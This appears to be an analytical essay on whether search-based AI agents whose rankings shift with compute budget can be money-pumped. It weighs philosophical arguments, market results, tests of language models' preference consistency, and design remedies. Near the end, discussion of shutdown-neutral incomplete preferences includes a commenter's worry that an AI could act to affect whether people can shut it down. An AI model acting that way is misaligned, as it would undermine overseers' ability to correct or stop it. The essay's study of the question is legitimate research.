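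One could still call this learning if β estimated something outside the model, such as how much risk a particular client is willing to bear. The client's later decisions could then show which value of β was closer. Without such a target, no event could show which portfolio is better.

The predictability test can't fill the gap, because a model can pass it without learning anything. Suppose the model tossed a coin, and heads lowered β by as much as the reasoning did, while tails raised it by the same amount. Heads would make the model choose the risky portfolio and tails the safe one. Each portfolio's score changes in proportion to β, so its expected score after the toss would equal its present score, which is what the test requires.

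## Whether an agent with changing budgets can be money-pumped

If an agent acts on one ranking at a small compute budget and on the opposite ranking at a large one, someone who trades with it at both budgets can collect a fee each time its ranking reverses. The trader doesn't need to know which of Llama's two attitudes to risk is better, which no event can show.

Suppose the agent can own the options in the four-option example, and any fee is subtracted from a trade's score. The agent starts with C, and the trader charges 0.05 per trade.

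| Budget | Offer | Score if the agent refuses | Score if it accepts | Fees paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | A in exchange for C | 0.40 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Large | C in exchange for A | 0.40 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.10 |

The agent accepts both offers. It owns C again, as it did at the start, and has lost 0.10.

According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, a money-pump argument tries to show that certain preferences are irrational. It describes a situation in which an otherwise rational agent with those preferences pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew all the offers in advance. For an agent whose budget changes, the argument has six premises:

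1. The agent's ranking of A and C reverses between the two budgets.
2. At each budget, the difference between their scores is larger than the fee.
3. The offer of A comes at the small budget and the offer of C at the large one.
4. The agent decides on each trade separately.
5. It forgets or ignores its earlier analysis.
6. The trader needs no knowledge that the agent lacks.

### Corrections and forgetting

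The agent has lost the fees it paid even if "C after a large search" is a different option from the C it had at the start. One could draw that distinction to deny that the agent's ranking reverses. Gustafsson replies to objections of this kind with the rule that two outcomes count as the same if rationality requires indifference between them.

A better objection is that the agent may make the second trade only to correct a mistake. Someone who buys a house, discovers that it is damp and sells it again also pays two sets of fees, but we wouldn't call their preferences irrational. If the large search is more accurate, the agent made a mistake at the small budget and paid to undo it.

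This defense works only once. If the agent discards its analysis after each decision, the next small search will rank A first again, and the trader can repeat both trades. After 100 rounds the agent has lost 10, and the trades can continue until it runs out of money. Many systems work this way. AlphaGo Zero discards most of its search tree after each move, and a language model that starts a new conversation has no access to its earlier reasoning unless someone has stored it.

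If the agent instead keeps its deepest analysis and uses it in every later decision, its loss stops at 0.10, because the large search ranked C first and the agent will refuse A even at the small budget. More generally, if an agent replaces an analysis only with a deeper one, the number of fees it pays for trades between two options is at most one more than the number of times their ranking flips. Here the ranking flips once and the agent pays two fees. If the ranking alternates at every ply from depth 1 to depth 14, it flips 13 times and the agent could pay 14 fees.

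Some rankings never stop flipping. In an earlier example, B always scores 0.50 while A's score alternates around 0.50, with a difference of 0.10/n at depth n. An agent that starts with A would pay a fixed fee of 0.04 at depths 1 and 2, but at depth 3 the difference is only 0.033 and the trades stop. A trader who set each fee just below the current difference could collect almost

0.10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n),

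which has no upper limit as n grows. But it grows very slowly, to about 0.75 at depth 1,000, and each extra ply usually multiplies the cost of the search. So an agent that remembers its analysis can still lose without limit in theory, but hardly in practice.

The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the arguments also leave out memory of past choices. An agent that remembers having just paid for A could refuse to pay again for C. Gustafsson's arguments rule this out by assuming decision-tree separability, the principle that what an agent should choose now depends only on the options it can still reach.

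### How large the fee can be

An agent that strictly prefers A to C should be willing to pay at least a small amount to swap C for A. Gustafsson treats this as a requirement of rationality, because otherwise an agent could escape every pump by preferring never to pay. Any loss is enough for his argument, since he takes the exploitation, not the amount lost, to be the sign of irrationality.

The amount of money a trader could extract matters to anyone who uses such an agent. Heinz found that many changes of best move in chess programs are switches between nearly equal moves. A trader could charge only a small fee for such a switch, and making the offers might cost more than the fees bring in. The trader could charge more for reversals with large differences in score, such as the discovery that Kramnik's capture loses, but a program that remembers them will not reverse again.

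A search-based agent may also pay to trade for an option that has a lower average value in its own search. In the earlier example of the learned prior, the network gives A a prior of 0.9, although A averages 0.40 and B averages 0.50. By Grill and colleagues' formula, A gets most of the visits unless B's average exceeds A's by more than 1.6λ, which is 0.157 with 100 simulations and 0.050 with 1,000. B's average is higher by 0.10, so A gets most of the visits with 100 simulations but not with 1,000.

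Suppose this program owns B, chooses the most visited option, and subtracts any fee from the average of the option it would buy. With 100 simulations, it will pay up to 0.057 for A, although A's average is lower even before the fee. With 1,000 simulations, it will pay almost 0.050 to get B back. It can therefore lose nearly 0.107 and end up with B again, although the averages for A and B never change.

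### Random choices at one budget

A program that relies on chance can lose fees even if its budget stays the same. Suppose a fresh search picks A over B with probability p, and the trader always offers whichever of the two the agent does not own. If the fee is too small to affect the choice, the agent owns A after any offer with probability p, regardless of what it owned before. At the next offer, the probability that it owns A and switches to B is p(1 − p), and the probability that it owns B and switches to A is the same. The average cost is therefore

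2p(1 − p) fees per offer.

In the earlier rollout example, where A's long-run win rate is five points higher than B's, p is about 0.76 with 100 rollouts per option, and the agent pays 0.36 fees per offer. With 1,000 rollouts, p is about 0.9875 and the agent pays 0.025. Ten times as much computation therefore reduces the loss by a factor of about 15.

The result changes if the agent trades only when the observed difference in win rates exceeds the fee. If an owner of B pays for A with probability a, and an owner of A pays for B with probability b, the agent accepts a fraction 2ab/(a + b) of offers in the long run.

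| Fee | Offers accepted with 100 rollouts | Loss per 1,000 offers | Offers accepted with 1,000 rollouts | Loss per 1,000 offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31% | 3.1 | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 14% | 6.8 | under 0.001% | under 0.001 |
| 0.10 | 3% | 3.1 | almost none | almost 0 |

With 100 rollouts, the trader earns most by charging a fee of about 0.045. A higher fee brings in more per trade, but the agent then gives up A only if its random error is larger. With 1,000 rollouts, errors that large are so rare that no fee earns more than about 0.07 per 1,000 offers.

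### Who sets the budget

The trader in the first example makes each offer at the budget where the agent will accept it, which increases the profit but isn't necessary for it. Suppose the trader always offers whatever the agent doesn't own, and half of the offers reach the agent at the small budget and half at the large one, in random order. The agent then picks A half of the time and C half of the time, so the same formula gives half a fee per offer on average, compared with a full fee when the trader controls the timing.

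If the designer fixes one budget permanently, a trader has no reversals between budgets to exploit. The agent may still have a preference cycle at that budget, as the earlier search with 30 simulations did. The smallest difference in score in that cycle was 0.05, so a trader could charge 0.04 for each of the three trades and take 0.12 per round.

The user often sets the budget, for example by choosing an effort level for Claude. The trader then can't control the budget directly, but may be able to infer it from how long the agent takes to reply. Deadlines and competing requests can also change how much reasoning a system completes in time, as they did in the tests by Barazandeh and colleagues.

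The agent is most vulnerable when the trader can also set the deadline. An offer of A that expires after a second forces a small search, while an offer of C that stays open for an hour permits a large one. Chess players have a milder form of this power, because moving quickly gives the opponent less time to think between turns.

### Why foresight is not enough

An agent that knows the offers in advance can avoid the simplest pump. At the small budget, it can predict that it will trade A back for C at the large one. Accepting A would leave it with C again and a loss of 0.10, so it refuses. Reasoning like this, from the last decision back to the first, is called backward induction.

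Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* showed that foresight doesn't protect an agent with cyclic preferences if the trader repeats offers the agent has refused. Philosophers had long thought that foresight would protect these agents too. Suppose the agent prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z. It starts with x and will receive three offers, each to move one step around the cycle for a small fee. It will accept the third offer because no others follow. At the second, it knows it will accept the third whatever it does now, so accepting leads two steps around the cycle and refusing leads one. It prefers the result of two steps, so it accepts. The same reasoning leads it to accept the first offer, and it ends up with x again after paying three fees.

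This argument works only if the agent still trusts its future rationality after making an irrational choice. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids that assumption. In its version, which *Money-Pump Arguments* also presents, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It owns A and will receive up to three offers, which end once it accepts one.

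| Offer | What accepting gives | What refusing leads to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A minus a small fee | B | Accept |
| Second | B | C | Accept |
| Third | C | A | Accept |

The agent pays the fee at once and keeps A, which it could have kept for free by refusing all three offers. It pays because it expects to trade A for B otherwise. The search with 30 simulations has preferences of this form, so it would also pay if it could predict its later choices.

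In both of these pumps, the agent's preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last. An agent whose preferences reverse between budgets may have no cycle at either budget, so exploiting it requires a different pump. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* provides a model for one. In its example, Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she owns a pint of each. For a small fee each time, a trader offers to swap her vanilla for strawberry, then her strawberry for chocolate, then her chocolate for vanilla. Refusing one exchange does not cancel the others, and each one gives her a flavor she prefers whatever she does about the other two, so she accepts all three. She ends up with the same three pints and less money.

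Suppose, similarly, that a search-based agent owns one A and one C, and that a collection's score is the sum of its items' scores. At the small budget it can exchange its C for a second A, and at the large budget it can exchange an A for a C. Each trade costs 0.05, and the agent will get both offers whatever it does.

| Trades accepted | Final holdings | Score at small budget | Score at large budget |
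|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A and C | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only at the small budget | Two A | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| Only at the large budget | Two C | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| Both | A and C | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At the small budget, accepting the first trade is better whether the agent expects to accept the later trade (0.90 instead of 0.75) or to refuse it (1.15 instead of 1.00). The same is true at the large budget. The agent therefore accepts both trades, even if it foresees everything, and loses 0.10. Refusing both would have scored higher at either budget.

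These numbers form a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The philosopher Brian Hedden has used this game to defend agents that fall for money pumps. He argues that two rational prisoners also reach a result that is worse for both, so a bad joint result doesn't prove that anyone was irrational. Gustafsson replies that the prisoners want different things, whereas an agent in his pumps has the same preferences at every decision and should be able to coordinate with itself. This reply doesn't apply to an agent that ranks A and C differently at different budgets.

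Dougherty notes that his pump fails if one decision causes a change in later ones. If refusing the first exchange made Jones refuse the others, she would do better to refuse the first. Tree reuse could create such a link in a search-based agent, because each decision affects what the next search starts with. But the link could also make the agent more likely to accept.

### Deciding on trades one by one

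Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that an agent that is logically and mathematically competent and prefers to be better off can be exploited only if it is "disunified". A disunified agent decides on each offer separately instead of choosing one plan for all of them. The claim covers both money pumps and Dutch books, whether the bookmaker offers the bets all at once or at different times.

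The agent with one A and one C illustrates the claim. If it could plan both trades in advance, it would never plan to accept both, because refusing both scores higher by either ranking. At the small budget, it would plan to accept the first trade and refuse the second. It would then own two A and have paid 0.05, which is a poor result by its later ranking, but it would not have been money-pumped.

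On this view, a money pump supports the advice that if you are going to decide things one by one, you had better have preferences that make this safe. It doesn't prove that any preferences are irrational in themselves. Deciding jointly is often difficult, especially over time, because an agent may be unable to commit to future choices. Rabinowicz therefore finds the arguments about trades at different times more compelling than those about simultaneous bets, which an agent can easily consider together.

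In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books*, Levi denies that money-pump arguments prove what their defenders claim. As Rabinowicz reports his reasoning, an agent facing the first offer can predict its later choices but cannot control them, so refusing every offer is not one of its options. The agent therefore never rejects an available option that would certainly have been better. Levi compares its losses to a tax on having cyclic preferences. On his view, rationality doesn't require an agent to change its preferences to avoid a tax, which would be like the fox deciding that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

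Rabinowicz answers with a modified case in which the agent could settle the whole series of decisions at the start but never does. The agent can then refuse everything, just as someone who considers simultaneous bets one by one can. Levi replied that such an agent is irrational simply because it ignores some of its options. Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much, since every real deliberation leaves out some options.

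He accepts a weaker requirement, that an agent considering an action should also consider some available action that is certain to do better, if there is one. The exploited agent meets this requirement because it considers only one trade at a time, never the option of accepting every offer. Refusing every offer is certain to do better than accepting every offer, but it isn't certain to do better than accepting the one trade the agent is considering.

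Limited computation strengthens Rabinowicz's side of this exchange. An agent that expects 20 offers, each of which it can accept or refuse, has 2²⁰ plans to compare, or just over a million. A search with 10,000 simulations could try fewer than 1% of them, so the agent would need a larger budget to follow the advice to consider all its options.

Gustafsson has another answer to Levi. He grants that the agent's first choice may be rational given its preferences, and that the agent can't make sure of keeping A without paying. But he says it can't because of how its own preferences are structured, so those preferences are at fault. This is persuasive for a cycle at one budget, but less so for a reversal between budgets. In that case the agent may have a perfectly good ordering at each budget, and it can't make sure of keeping A because someone else can change how long it thinks.

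Levi separately objects that cyclic preferences leave no rational choice from the whole cycle, since each option is worse than some other option. An agent whose preferences reverse between budgets doesn't have this problem, because it picks A from the full menu at the small budget and C at the large one.

Being safe from money pumps doesn't require a preference ordering either. Cubitt and Sugden (*On money pumps*, 2001) prove that behavior can be invulnerable to money pumps while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. Such behavior can also meet a requirement they call maximal opportunism, so an agent can be safe without turning down every trade. They need two further conditions to derive choices that fit an ordering. An agent that keeps its deepest analysis is a partial example. Its losses on A and C stop after one flip, even though its choices over its whole history fit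 no single ranking of the two.

### Losing to a deeper search

A trader can also profit by knowing more than the agent. Suppose a trader with a large budget finds that A is worth 0.40 and C is worth 0.60, and trades an A for the agent's C while the agent still relies on its small search. If the trader is right, the agent loses 0.20 in one trade. This isn't a money pump, because the agent ends up with something different and the trader's profit depends on being right about A and C. In a money pump, the trader gets the original goods back and keeps the fees, so the trader doesn't need to know what the goods are worth.

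Even a fully rational agent can lose to someone who knows more. Rabinowicz therefore requires that the trader know no more than the agent does, and *Money-Pump Arguments* requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance. A search-based agent has trouble meeting these conditions. At the small budget, it doesn't know that a larger search would put C above A, because it hasn't run that search. A trader who picks A and C based on the scores from both budgets knows something the agent doesn't.

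But a trader who keeps offering whatever the agent doesn't own doesn't need to see the scores. The trader relies only on the agent's tendency to change its rankings, which the agent could learn from its own record, as in the predictability test. The pump then counts more clearly against the agent, though the agent will refuse some of the offers.

Rabinowicz's claim about disunified agents also has an exception. An agent that doesn't recognize a logical truth can accept a single bet that is certain to lose, so considering all its decisions together would not prevent the loss. Every chess program with a limited search is vulnerable to this kind of loss.

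### Competition between traders

So far, the agent has dealt with a single trader. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that competition can prevent money-pumping. They study consumers whose preferences change over time and who may be wrong about their own future behavior. A monopolist could exploit such consumers, but in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they had.

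Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example in which the reversal depends on the day instead of the compute budget. A consumer owns 3 units of goods for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. The amounts consumed on the three days are c₁, c₂ and c₃. On day 1 the consumer values them at

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

and on day 2 values the rest at

ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

On day 1, the consumer wants equal amounts for days 2 and 3. On day 2, they want twice as much for day 2 as for day 3, a change they did not expect. A monopolist can offer a new arrangement each day that the consumer finds just good enough to accept.

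| | With one trader | With competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The monopolist leaves the consumer with less on all three days and takes about 0.33 of the original 6 units. When traders compete, each has to offer better terms than the others, so the consumer returns to the starting point and loses nothing. A consumer who foresees the change on day 2 also loses nothing to the monopolist.

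In the four-option example, competing traders would similarly undercut the fee of 0.05 until it barely covered the cost of a trade. But the theorem assumes that the value of what consumers have in one period doesn't depend on what they have in other periods. Without this condition or a substitute, consumers with changing tastes are in general open to a money pump, according to *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*. An earlier version of *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) finds that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if agents misjudge their own future behavior. An agent that doesn't expect its budget to change makes this mistake.

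Competition also doesn't prevent every kind of loss. Laibson describes a consumer who starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days 1, 2 and 3, foresees that their preferences will change on day 2, and ends up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is the same, so nobody has pumped the consumer, but the result is worse by the preferences of each of the three days. On day 1 the consumer knows that they will later move goods from day 3 to day 2, so their best option is to consume more on day 1.

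Competition does less to reduce the profits sellers make from random errors. Laibson also considers customers who choose between identical products after adding a random error to the value of each. Sellers can charge more than their costs because some customers will overrate their product. With normally distributed errors, increasing the number of sellers from 10 to a million only reduces this margin by about two thirds. A program that estimates values from a few rollouts makes errors of roughly this kind, so it could overpay even in a market with many sellers.

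### Evidence from language models and shoppers

Buchanan and Foster name the money pump as a risk of letting language models make economic decisions, because a counterparty could drain the owner's wealth if the model's choices formed a cycle. They tested twelve models for transitivity and five other properties, using menus of investments that differed in expected return and risk. Transitivity held perfectly or almost perfectly, so a counterparty using the standard pump would find few cycles to exploit. However, the models answered with a single token, so the test could not detect reversals that longer reasoning might cause.

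The models did worse on tests of whether presentation affected their preferences. They showed the position bias described earlier, and adding a plainly inferior third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. The effect on the ranking was small unless two options were nearly tied, but a trader who chooses what to offer can easily arrange near ties.

When Llama reasoned before choosing, its bias toward the portfolio listed first was worth 14.4 percentage points of return. A trader who wrote the offers might exploit this bias by always listing the new portfolio first. If the estimate is right, Llama would usually agree to switch back and forth between two equally attractive portfolios, even if each switch cost it several percentage points of return. This is a prediction from separate choices, since the models in the experiment picked one option from each menu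 and did not trade. The pump would work at a fixed budget, so its success would not show that a trader could exploit reversals between budgets.

Economists can estimate such losses without running any trades. The Money Pump Index, which Echenique and colleagues introduced in 2011, measures the share of a shopper's spending that a trader could have taken by exploiting inconsistent purchases. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who pays $11 for one basket of goods when another would have cost $8. After prices change, the shopper pays $9 for the second basket when the first would have cost $7. The shopper has paid $3 more than necessary in the first purchase and $2 more in the second, so the index is $5 out of the $20 spent, or 25%.

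The index is hard to compute for long cycles, since 25 purchases allow more than a trillion cycles of length ten. Kader estimates the average by random sampling and applies the method to supermarket records, in which 396 households made purchases that a trader could have exploited. A researcher could compute the same index for an AI agent that shops at several compute budgets and compare it with the index at each budget alone. The difference would estimate how much of the possible loss comes from changes in the budget.

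## Ways to prevent the losses and what they cost

A designer can protect a search-based agent by changing its budget, memory, trading rule or evaluator. In the four-option example, the trader sells the agent option A at the small budget and option C at the large one, charging 0.05 each time, so the agent loses 0.10 per round. Each of the following remedies stops or limits this loss but has a drawback.

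### The same effort for every option

If the agent always searches at the large budget, it keeps C and refuses A. If it always searches at the small budget, it pays 0.05 once for A and then keeps A. Either way, it never pays to get back something it gave up.

The search effort has to be the same for each option, because the search that split a fixed total of 30 simulations among its options still had a preference cycle. A fixed budget also doesn't prevent losses from random errors.

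Suppose a small search takes one second and a large one takes 60, and 10 decisions out of 100 need the large one. A program that could recognize those 10 would take 690 seconds for all 100. Using the large search every time takes 6,000 seconds, almost nine times as long. Using the small search every time takes 100 seconds but leaves the 10 hard decisions open to error. Sharing the 690 seconds equally gives each decision 6.9 seconds, which is more than the easy ones need and too little for the hard ones.

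A designer may not be able to hold a language model's effort constant. Hu and Wang found that effort settings limit the length of the reasoning but don't determine it.

### Keeping the deepest analysis

An agent that stores the scores from its large search and reuses them loses 0.10 in the first round and nothing after that. Storing four scores takes almost no memory. But if the agent rarely meets exactly the same options again, it has to store much of the search as well. At AlphaZero's speed in chess, one minute of search covers 3.6 million positions, most of which will never come up again.

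Stored results also go out of date. Suppose C's true value drops to 0.30 after the large search. A new small search might detect this, but an agent that replaces an analysis only with a deeper one will still score C at 0.60. The designer could make stored results expire after a day, but the trader could then sell the agent another round every day. Also, where longer searches make choices worse, the agent keeps the worse choice.

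The agent's choices now depend on its history, so two copies of one program can disagree. Suppose a company runs two copies, and only one has done the large search. The copy without it swaps C for A, and the other swaps A for C. The company still owns one A and one C, but it has paid 0.10. A language model that starts a new conversation is like the copy that hasn't done the search, so this remedy requires all the copies to share a memory.

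### Trading only when the gap is large

Suppose the agent trades only if the new option scores more than 0.20 above the one it owns. The scores of A and C differ by exactly 0.20 at both budgets, so the agent refuses both swaps.

A margin of this kind can rule out cycles. Suppose each option has a fixed value, and its score stays within e of that value at every budget. The difference between two scores can then be wrong by at most 2e. If the margin is at least 2e, every trade moves the agent to an option with a higher fixed value, so no series of trades can return it to its starting option. In the example, A, B and C stay within 0.10 of 0.50, and D stays within 0.05 of 0.25, so a margin of 0.20 is enough.

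A margin makes the agent refuse some real improvements. If the large search is right and the agent owns A, it gives up a gain of 0.20 by refusing C. When e is 0.10, the agent is certain to accept an improvement only if it exceeds 0.40, because the scores can understate an improvement by up to 0.20. Random errors, such as those from rollouts, may exceed any practical margin, so a margin makes the resulting losses rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

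The agent could instead use a rule that needs no number. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes an inertia condition from the economist Truman Bewley. Under this condition, a person with an incomplete ordering leaves a default option only for something the ordering ranks higher. If the default is whatever the agent owns, and the ordering includes only the preferences that hold at every budget, the agent will trade D for A, B or C but never swap among those three.

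Inertia can make the agent miss a gain that takes two trades. Suppose it owns A, can trade A for B, and can then trade B for A+, which scores 0.05 more than A at both budgets. The shared ordering doesn't rank A and B, so the agent refuses the first trade and never gets A+.

### Making a plan and keeping to it

In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice. A resolute agent chooses a plan for the whole series of decisions and carries it out, even at points where it would have chosen differently without the plan. In the example, the agent starts with C and has three possible plans.

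| Plan | Final holding | Score at small budget | Score at large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse A | C | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Buy A and keep it | A, less 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Buy A, then buy C back | C, less 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The agent buys A and keeps it if it plans at the small budget, and refuses A if it plans at the large budget. It never chooses the plan with both trades.

The early plan doesn't have to overrule all later preferences. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen wants a plan the agent can defend both when making it and when acting on it. Refusing A meets this standard if the alternative is to make both trades, because refusing scores 0.10 higher at either budget.

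The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains the case for resoluteness with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you will already have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. Because you know this now, you can't form the intention. McClennen and David Gauthier argue that a rational person follows whichever way of deliberating serves their concerns best, even if it sometimes requires an action that doesn't serve them best. Such a person would drink the toxin and get the million. Others find it absurd to call drinking rational.

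In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of what happens when an agent adopts a plan and rejects each as a reply to money-pump arguments.

| What adopting a plan does | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| The agent follows the plan against its own preference | Acting against one's overall preference is irrational |
| The agent changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it has to give up its old preferences to be safe, they were at fault |
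| The agent can no longer deviate | People with plans can still deviate, and a way to bind oneself would be an extra option |
| The agent gains a second-order preference for steadfastness | That preference belongs in its overall preferences |
| The agent cares about keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | A past decision is no reason to act once the reasons for it are gone |
| The agent follows the plan unless it prefers to deviate | This doesn't stop pumps in which it does prefer to deviate, and otherwise deviating isn't irrational |

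These objections matter less to a designer who only wants to stop the losses. The designer can write code that prevents the agent from deviating, or change its preferences, without showing that the old preferences were rational. But binding the agent can have drawbacks, which the designer has to compare with the expected losses.

Planning also takes computation. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, warns that comparing all possible plans may be infeasible even in medium-sized problems. The usual shortcut, dynamic programming, uses backward induction to solve each part separately. It fails when the best choice in one part depends on the rest, which happens with the resolute agents Jaffray studies because they are averse to unknown probabilities. An agent that adds up scores and fees can still use the shortcut if it applies its present scores to every later decision.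 For 20 offers to swap A and C, it then needs at most 40 comparisons to choose among about a million plans.

Jaffray also proposes a weaker commitment, in which the agent promises only to take steps that belong to at least one undominated plan. A plan is dominated if another is never worse and sometimes better. This makes the agent immune to money pumps, because any plan in which the agent pays to return to an earlier position is dominated. In the example, the agent could buy A but not buy C back. Jaffray shows that the agent can still end up with a dominated plan in other problems.

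A more serious difficulty is that the agent makes its plan before it has done most of its searching. Suppose the large search correctly values A at 0.40 and C at 0.60. A resolute agent that planned at the small budget ends up with A after paying 0.05, for a net value of 0.35. An agent that makes both trades ends up with C after paying 0.10, for a net value of 0.50. The trader would have to pump the second agent three times before it was worse off than the resolute one.

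*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* describes the same difficulty for "updateless" agents, which choose in advance how to respond to anything they might observe. If the agent lacks only observations, it can choose a simple policy at the start and follow it. If it also lacks computation, its later versions will know more logic than it does, and it can't specify a response to every result they might reach. It has to give control to a more powerful program that it doesn't understand.

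In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the post's author says that an agent can respond better if it lets its later actions depend on later thinking, but that others may then be able to exploit it. The agent has to decide how much of this dependence to allow before it has thought much. One commenter proposes that agents always use the results of their own computation and be updateless only about observations. Under this proposal, the four-option agent would follow each new search, so it would still need a memory to limit its losses.

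### Refusing anything worse than an option already turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a rule under which an agent with incomplete preferences never takes an option it ranks strictly below one it has already turned down. Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown, and the rule is meant to keep those systems from harming their own interests.

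The rule fits the ordering that all budgets share, which leaves A, B and C unranked. The agent starts with C and pays 0.05 for A, which the rule permits. The trader then offers C back for another 0.05. The agent refuses, because at any budget C with 0.10 in fees is worse than the C it started with. It ends up with A instead of C and has paid one fee. The agent can apply the rule here without search, because it only has to know that it prefers C without fees to C with them.

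Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* extends the idea to a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent considers the plans that are acceptable given its present preferences, excludes any that were worse than another such plan at an earlier point, and picks freely among the rest. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never pursues a plan it ranks below another available one, provided its preferences stay stable and contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The shared ordering meets both conditions if the agent has an ordering at each budget.

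Supporters of the rule point out that it never makes an agent act against its preferences, which is true if the agent's preferences are the ones that all its budgets share. If they are those of the current search, the rule can make the agent act against them and prevent it from correcting a mistake. At the large budget, for example, C with 0.10 in fees scores 0.50 and A with 0.05 in fees scores 0.35, but the rule makes the agent keep A.

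Gustafsson's objection to old plans applies here too. Once the agent has traded C away, it can no longer have C without paying, so the lost opportunity is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect its next choice. Petersen's rule uses the past only to choose among options that the agent's preferences leave open, so it is easier to defend for an agent with the shared ordering than for one that strictly prefers C at the large budget.

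Another worry is that each refusal restricts later choices, so the agent gradually comes to behave as if its ordering were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling and examines it for agents that don't foresee their later options. For these agents, it never happens unless new options appear, and even then the number of mutually unranked options limits how far it can go. For example, an agent that can rank holidays against holidays and courses against courses, but not holidays against courses, may settle on the best holiday and the best course but can still choose either one.

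A critic in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* returns to the case where trading A for B makes it possible to get A+. An agent that foresees this will give up A for B, although it doesn't rank B above A. The critic fears that an AI system could reason the same way and take steps that affect whether people can shut it down. Petersen replies that the agent may still end up with either B or A+, so it hasn't acquired a preference between them. The two points are compatible, because an agent can lack a preference between two final outcomes and still reliably act to avoid a third.

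### Training the evaluator on the results of search

AlphaZero trains its network on the results of its searches, a method researchers call distillation. Each new search therefore starts closer to the conclusions of earlier ones, and a small search can reach results that used to require a large one.

Training can stop the pump without making the two searches agree completely. Suppose it moves the small-budget scores in the example a fraction t of the way towards the fixed large-budget scores. At the small budget, A then scores 0.60 − 0.20t and C scores 0.40 + 0.20t. With a fee of 0.05, the agent stops buying A when t reaches 0.375, and it ranks A and C the same way at both budgets once t is above 0.5.

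The large-budget scores won't stay the same, because the large search also uses the newly trained network. The search may explore different continuations and rank B first, which creates a new reversal. MuZero also trains its network on search results, yet it scored higher with search than without in Hamrick and colleagues' tests, so its search and its network must still have ranked some moves differently.

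Agreement between budgets doesn't make a ranking correct. If the large search overrates an option because of an error in the evaluator, training can spread that mistake to the small budget. The agent may then be safe from the money pump but still overrate the option at both budgets. Training also works best on situations like those in the training data, and a trader can look for unfamiliar ones. It also takes a lot of compute, because the agent has to run many searches to produce that data.

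### Judging the program as a whole

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian judge a program by how well it does overall with the computer it has. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better on average in the same environment. In symbols, it is the program l that maximizes

V(l, M, E),

where M is the machine, E is the environment, and V is the expected utility of running l on M in E.

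Russell and Subramanian argue that one can construct programs that provably meet this standard, and they identify a class of agent designs for which finding the best configuration is computationally feasible. They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, the program would do at least as well on sufficiently hard problems as any rival on the original machine.

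A bounded-optimal program may need to vary its budget, because the value of further computation varies. That value is the expected improvement in the final choice, minus the value of the compute used, so a search that can't change the choice isn't worth running, even if it changes the scores. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of finding a strong reply to A, a longer search raised the expected score of the final choice by 0.06, so it was worth running if the extra compute was worth less than that.

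Estimating this value also takes computation, and so would deciding whether the estimate is worth making. Bounded optimality avoids this regress by comparing complete programs, including their rules for when to stop searching.

Suppose an agent faces 100 decisions, and a large search improves the result by 0.30 in ten of them and not at all in the rest. Each large search costs 0.05 more than a small one.

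| Program | Gain from better choices | Cost of extra search | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the small search | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always uses the large search | 3.0 | 5.0 | −2.0 |
| Uses the large search only for the ten hard decisions | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Of the three programs, only the one that varies its budget has reversals between budgets that a trader could exploit. At 0.10 per round, the trader would have to complete 25 rounds during these decisions to cancel that program's advantage over the one that always uses the small search. If the trader completes fewer, varying the budget is still better than always using the small search.

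Whether an agent needs protection, and which kind, therefore depends on its environment. A chess program doesn't need any, because nobody offers to trade moves with it for a fee. An agent that trades in a market where others set the deadlines would probably do better with a stored analysis or a margin, even if that sometimes made it miss an improvement.

The comparison also requires a measure of success that doesn't come from the search, such as an owner's profit. Llama's changing aversion to risk has no such measure until someone decides how much risk the model should accept.
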